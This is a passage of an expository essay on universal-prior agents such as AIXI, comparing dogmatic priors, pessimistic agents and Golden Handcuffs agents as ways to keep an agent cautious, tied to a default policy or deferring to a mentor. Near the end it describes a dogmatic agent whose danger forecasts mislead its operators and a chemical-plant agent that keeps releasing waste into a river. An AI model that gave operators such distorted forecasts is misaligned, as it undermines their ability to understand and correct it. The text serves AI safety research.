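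## What would make a fearful prior principled rather than arbitrary?

The pessimistic agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent are cautious without a default policy, but their designers must still choose a reference machine, a mentor and a degree of caution. A dogmatic prior seems more arbitrary, because the same construction can protect any computable policy or make the agent reckless. We need a standard for telling principled fearful priors from arbitrary ones. Perhaps the fear should not depend on the reference machine, or the prior should treat heavens and hells alike. Perhaps the prior should match what people know about danger, or express what somebody actually believes.

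### How far a dogmatic machine is from an ordinary one

A designer can build a dogmatic prior into the reference machine by giving the punishing environment a very short program. Leike and Hutter consider a test that might expose such a machine. It counts the extra bits that the suspect machine needs to run an ordinary machine's programs, and the extra bits that the ordinary machine needs to run the suspect machine's programs. If both numbers are small, the designer had little room to give short programs to strange environments.

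Leike and Hutter give upper bounds for their own bad machines. Here U is the ordinary machine and U′ the bad one:

| Prior built into U′ | Extra bits to run U′ on U | Extra bits to run U on U′ |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior for a lifetime of m steps | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic prior for policy π and threshold ε | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes U simulate itself.

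The indifference prior fails the test if the agent lives long. For a lifetime of a million steps, U′ may need a million extra bits to run programs written for U. Under the dogmatic prior, U′ needs only 7 extra bits when ε = 0.01, and 30 when ε is one in a billion.

In the other direction, the number of added bits depends mainly on the default policy. A default that follows a 10,000-bit operating manual may add about 10,000 bits, but "do nothing" adds hardly any. The test can therefore catch a complicated default, but not a designer who paralyses the agent by choosing "do nothing".

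Seven bits raise the bound on a predictor's wrong guesses by only about 10, but they can determine what an acting agent does for the rest of its life. Leike and Hutter also point out that the test only moves the problem to the choice of U.

### The search for a natural machine

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) tries to identify natural machines without choosing one first. It begins with an ordinary machine and a string of a million coin tosses. A second machine prints this string if its program starts with 0, and if the program starts with 1, runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The string has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000) on the ordinary machine and more than ½ on the second.

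The odd machine needs one bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the odd one. Müller proposed that unnatural machines are hard to imitate in general.

He turned this into a random walk between machines. At each step, the current machine reads one random bit, and the walk moves to the machine whose behaviour matches how the current one handles the rest of its input. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that one. From the odd machine above, the walk moves straight to the ordinary one and is very unlikely to return. If the walk spent a stable share of its time on each machine in the long run, regardless of where it began, that share would measure how natural the machine is.

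Müller proved that no such stable shares exist for the set of all universal machines. He constructed an endless chain of machines, each imitating the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1 along the chain, so a walk that enters the chain may never leave it. He compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly imitates slightly altered copies of itself.

He also gives a more general reason. If we swap the outputs 01000 and 10111 on every machine, the altered machines imitate one another exactly as the originals did, so the two strings must have the same probability. Other swaps show that infinitely many more strings must have that probability too. Infinitely many strings can be equally probable only if their probability is zero, so every string would have probability zero.

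In practice, such a swap amounts to renaming. A physicist encoding the state of a gas can list the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and nothing about the gas makes one order correct. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. Some smaller sets of machines have stable shares, but renaming turns each set into another that is just as good.

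Averaging over all machines doesn't help either. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) proves that giving a weight to every universal machine and averaging their priors produces exactly the same set of universal priors that single machines already provide. Any universal prior for prediction, however skewed, is therefore such an average under some choice of weights. Young notes that this theorem is closely related to the lemma Leike and Hutter used to build the dogmatic prior.

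Two recent papers suggest accepting the problem. One of them, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), proposes that people agree on a "Schelling point" machine, which each person would pick because everyone else is likely to pick it. They could still write programs in their favourite languages, but an interpreter would add to each program's length. A designer could then no longer hide a fear of exploring in the choice of machine and would have to add it openly. But the agreement wouldn't show that the machine's weights suit an agent that has to act.

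*Realism about the external world* (2026) counts a claim as a prediction of its theory only if the claim holds for every universal machine. Under this rule, AIXI would give almost no advice about what to do, because any computable policy that keeps earning some reward is optimal under some universal mixture.

The two cautious agents also depend on the machine, but only to a limited extent. If one machine needs a t-bit translator to run another's programs, switching machines can make an event's description about t bits longer. The designer may then have to multiply L by 2^t for the Golden Handcuffs agent, or divide 1 − β by 2^t for the pessimistic agent. This factor is 128 for 7 bits and about 10¹⁵⁰ for 500 bits. In principle, the designer can still compensate for an unfortunate machine by adjusting L or β. The fear of leaving one particular policy, by contrast, dominates only on a machine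 that somebody built for that purpose or that is accidentally biased.

### Heavens as well as hells

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as believers even if they doubt that God exists, because they could gain an infinite reward and risk only a finite loss. According to the many-gods objection, the same reasoning supports incompatible ways of life, since another god might reward doubters and punish believers. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could argue the same way.

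A dogmatic prior is open to the objection that it is arbitrary, because a universal prior also contains an environment that sends the agent to heaven for leaving its default policy. This environment's program can differ from the punishing environment's only in returning a reward of 1 instead of 0. Unless a designer has interfered, there is no obvious reason for one to have much more weight than the other.

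Equal weights don't make the agent indifferent, however. Suppose a departure leads to heaven with probability q, to hell with the same probability, and otherwise changes nothing. If the agent's current value is V, the departure is worth

q × 1 + q × 0 + (1 − 2q) × V = V + q(1 − 2V)

The departure lowers an agent's current value by 0.9q if that value is 0.95, leaves it unchanged if it is 0.5, and raises it by 0.8q if it is 0.1. A value of 0.95 therefore falls to 0.941 and a value of 0.1 rises to 0.108 when q = 0.01.

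The successful agent's prior gives hell no more weight than heaven, but the agent is cautious because it would gain only 0.05 in heaven and lose 0.95 in hell. Once q is above 0.05, it refuses every departure. Even a departure that would otherwise bring full reward forever is worth only 1 − q, which is less than the 0.95 the agent gets by staying.

A designer could make a dogmatic prior even-handed by splitting the extra weight between the punishing environment and a copy that rewards the first departure from the default policy with heaven. With ε = 0.01, each environment has a weight of about 0.495, and any departure is worth between 0.495 and 0.505. The prior still protects a good default policy, such as one worth 0.6, but the agent will now leave a poor one, such as one worth 0.3.

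The balance between heaven and hell again depends on the machine. If heaven takes two bits fewer to describe than hell, it is four times as likely, and the agent will gamble until its own value reaches 0.8 instead of 0.5. Leike and Hutter mention a "symmetric" universal prior that gives an agent acting at random a score of exactly ½. One way to get this symmetry is to pair each environment with an equally weighted copy in which every reward r becomes 1 − r. Müller's renaming, which prevented the search for a natural machine from succeeding, is useful here because the designer knows which two environments should count equally.

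The Golden Handcuffs agent relies on the same effect. Ebtekar and Cohen explain that the designer doesn't need negative rewards. The prior can allow rewards from 0 to 1 while the designer compresses the real ones into a band of width 1/(L + 1) at the top. With L = 999, real rewards lie between 0.999 and 1. An agent that used to receive 0.8 now receives 0.9998, so it refuses any departure for which q is above 0.0002.

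This agent is cautious without extra weight on hell, but its caution still depends on how the designer scales the rewards. If the designer compressed the same rewards into the bottom of the range, the agent would have almost nothing to lose and would take nearly any gamble.

### When inaction is dangerous too

In its strictest form, the precautionary principle forbids any action that might cause a catastrophe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that it forbids inaction as well. A vaccine may have side effects, but banning it leaves people exposed to the disease, so the principle, applied consistently, rules out both permitting the vaccine and banning it.

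A universal prior also contains environments that send the agent to hell for sticking to its default past a certain step. If sticking to the default and leaving it are equally likely to lead to hell, and are otherwise worth the same, the fear of hell gives no reason to prefer either.

Experience can break this tie. Suppose an agent gives a total weight of 0.1 to environments that punish it for still following its default at some step between 1 and 1,000, 0.1 to an environment that punishes leaving the default, and 0.8 to ordinary environments. After 1,000 steps under the default without punishment, the agent has ruled out every environment that punishes staying. It has never tried leaving, so the environment that punishes leaving is still possible, and its weight has risen to about 0.11.

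A prior that starts out even-handed can make the agent wary of new actions after a long and successful run. The run's success gives the agent a reason to trust what is familiar, and that reason grows stronger as the run gets longer. A dogmatic prior makes the agent as afraid at its first step, when it knows nothing about its options, as it is after a million steps.

The pessimistic agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent have a third option, which is to hand control to a mentor when every course of action looks too dangerous. But the mentor's action could lead to hell in some of the same environments, and neither agent checks for this before deferring for safety reasons. Their designers exempt the mentor from the precaution they impose on the agent, much as a dogmatic prior exempts the default policy. Each exemption is justified only to the extent that the designer has good reason to trust the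 mentor or the default policy.

### What people know about danger

Those reasons can come from knowledge about the world. In the earlier example, a physics experiment would destroy the planet if one of two theories is true. Let p be the probability of that theory, and suppose the current state of affairs is worth 0.6 and destruction is worth 0. If the other theory is true, the result would raise the value from 0.6 to 0.66. Running the experiment is then worth (1 − p) × 0.66, which is more than 0.6 only if p is below 1/11, or about 0.09.

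Physicists should run the experiment if they have good grounds to put p at one in a billion, but not if they consider the two theories equally likely. An agent that tries a random available action once every hundred steps will eventually run it in both cases, while an agent with a dogmatic prior will refuse in both if its default doesn't include the experiment, so neither agent uses what the physicists know.

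Bayesians disagree about what should determine a prior probability like p. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes a subjectivist "establishment view" that goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. On this view, a rational agent must have degrees of belief that fit together and must update them on the evidence, but there are no restrictions on its prior. An agent with a dogmatic prior meets both requirements, so subjectivists can't call it irrational. They can still object that the prior doesn't express anyone's opinion. If the designer thinks one departure in a thousand is ruinous, the agent's prior should reflect that figure, not 99 per cent.

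Objective Bayesians look for reasons that would fix the prior for everyone. For example, they might treat symmetrical possibilities alike or give more weight to simple hypotheses. Some advocates of Solomonoff's prior believe it solves the problem of induction in this way.

Sterkenburg is sceptical, partly because the argument for universal priors does not clearly depend on simplicity. A universal prior succeeds in the long run because it dominates its rivals, meaning that it gives every outcome at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any rival gives it. A dogmatic prior does this too, so the strongest argument for universal priors gives no reason to prefer an ordinary one to a dogmatic one.

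Sterkenburg also uses an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any such predictor, one can construct a computable sequence it never learns by running the predictor and always choosing a next bit to which it assigns a probability of at most ½. Every method that runs on a real computer must therefore make restrictive assumptions. Calling such a method an approximation to Solomonoff's prior doesn't justify those assumptions, because any computable method counts as an approximation if one chooses a suitable universal machine.

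Sterkenburg recommends asking what a learning method assumes and where those assumptions are appropriate. A dogmatic prior assumes that leaving the default is almost certainly ruinous. That assumption may be close enough to the truth for a ship in a dense minefield, but it is badly wrong for a delivery robot in an office.

Records of what happened to others can help settle such questions. In Young's theory, the predictor starts with a weight for each machine and updates it on a dataset of separate sequences, which it treats as independent samples from one source. His sequences contain no actions, but the same arithmetic would apply to the histories of other robots with the same default. Suppose a dogmatic machine has a weight of 0.99 and an ordinary machine 0.01, and the dogmatic machine gives a harmless departure from the default about a hundredth of the probability that the ordinary one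 does. After one record of such a departure, the two machines have about the same weight. After three, the dogmatic machine's weight is about 0.0001.

These records count as evidence because the designer has assumed that all the robots are alike. Nothing that an agent with a standard dogmatic prior sees other robots do counts in this way.

Records can also mislead, especially about the worst dangers. If 100 ships leave a swept channel and 40 of them sink with their logs, the surviving 60 logs contain no sign of a mine. A designer who fits the prior to those logs has to allow for the missing ones.

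The two cautious agents treat novelty as a sign of danger, a choice based on knowledge about learning. Ebtekar and Cohen argue that an agent is most likely to generalise wrongly in situations unlike any it has seen.

But an action's novelty is often a poor measure of its danger. A robot's first wave at a visitor is as new as its first drive off the top of the stairs, and the robot learns which is dangerous only from what its mentor does.

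### Beliefs and preferences

A designer might answer that the 99 per cent was meant as a device to keep the agent on its default policy rather than as a belief. This is partly right, because the choices of an agent that maximizes expected utility depend only on the products of probabilities and utilities. If the designer doubles the weight of an environment and halves the utility of everything that happens in it, the agent chooses exactly as before. Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, and it means that an observer who sees only an agent's choices cannot always tell what it believes from what it wants.

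A dogmatic prior can be translated exactly into a preference for conformity. Give the agent the ordinary mixture ξ, and let it count rewards in full for as long as it follows the default policy π. From its first departure on, multiply every reward by

ε / (1 + ε)

which is about 0.0099 when ε = 0.01. This is the weight of ξ under the dogmatic prior while the agent follows π, and the punishing environment contributes nothing after a departure. The two agents therefore assign the same value to every plan.

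They also behave alike after a departure, when both pick whatever looks best under ξ. The agent with the preference scales down the value of all its options equally, which leaves their ranking unchanged. The dogmatic agent's ranking is also unchanged, because all its options are worth 0 in the punishing environment.

The two agents give different answers, however, when someone asks what would happen if they took an untried action. Let d be the probability under ξ that the action leads to permanent zero reward. The agent with the preference forecasts d. The dogmatic agent forecasts about

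0.9901 + 0.0099d

The agent estimates the danger of a harmless action at 99 per cent and that of a certainly fatal one at 100 per cent. Its operators learn almost nothing from these estimates unless they know the default policy and ε, which let them work backwards to d.

The chemical plant agent, whose default releases waste into a river, predicts that rewards will almost certainly end forever if it closes the outlet. Yet it may predict that they will continue if a worker closes the same outlet by hand, because only the agent's own actions count as departures from the default. Engineers who believed the first prediction would look for a nonexistent fault in the plant. If the designer had instead given the agent a preference for the default, it would correctly predict that closing the outlet is safe, but still leave it open. The engineers would then know that the problem was in the agent's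 goals.

A preference can also be firmer than a belief. A designer might want every departure, not just the first, to reduce the value of later rewards to a hundredth. To get the same effect from a belief, the designer would need an agent that expects hell with a probability of 99 per cent at each new departure, however many earlier ones had been harmless. An agent with a universal prior cannot hold this belief forever, because it must give some weight to a world without such punishments, and each harmless departure multiplies the odds of that world by 100. If that weight starts at one in a million, the odds are about even after three departures.

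Whether this counts for or against using a belief depends on what the designer wants. A designer who thinks departures are dangerous should want the agent to change its mind if they turn out to be safe. But if the designer wants obedience regardless of the danger, they can specify that as a preference without altering the agent's forecasts.

The pessimistic agent keeps its beliefs separate from its caution. It uses a worst-case value to make decisions, but its weights are those of an ordinary Bayesian, so its operators could still ask it for an honest forecast. The Golden Handcuffs agent looks less honest because it takes seriously rewards of −L that its designer knows will never come. The version with squeezed rewards mostly avoids this objection, since the designer could send the low rewards the agent considers possible but has decided not to. When it plans, the agent still makes one false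 assumption, that no mentor will ever take over.

### What the designer still has to choose

None of these agents follows from the idea of a universal prior alone. Each needs a discount factor as well as the following choices:

| Agent | What sets the degree of caution | Whose behaviour it trusts | Other free choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI with a dogmatic prior | ε | The default policy π | The machine behind ξ |
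| Pessimistic agent | β | The mentor | The machine, the limits on computing time, and how readily the agent defers |
| Golden Handcuffs agent | L | One or more mentors | The machine, how often each mentor takes over, and the schedule for exploration |

The numbers β and L determine how cautious the agent is but don't single out a policy for protection. Ebtekar and Cohen expect that it will take experiments to find out whether some value of L gives both enough safety and enough performance for real tasks.

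The choice of mentor matters more. A mentor can be as foolish as a default policy, but it can also be a person who is present when something unexpected happens. A default policy has to be a program that the designer completes in advance. When a pipe leaks gas in the office building, a default policy that doesn't account for gas keeps recirculating the air. A caretaker can smell the gas and open the vents if the agent yields control.
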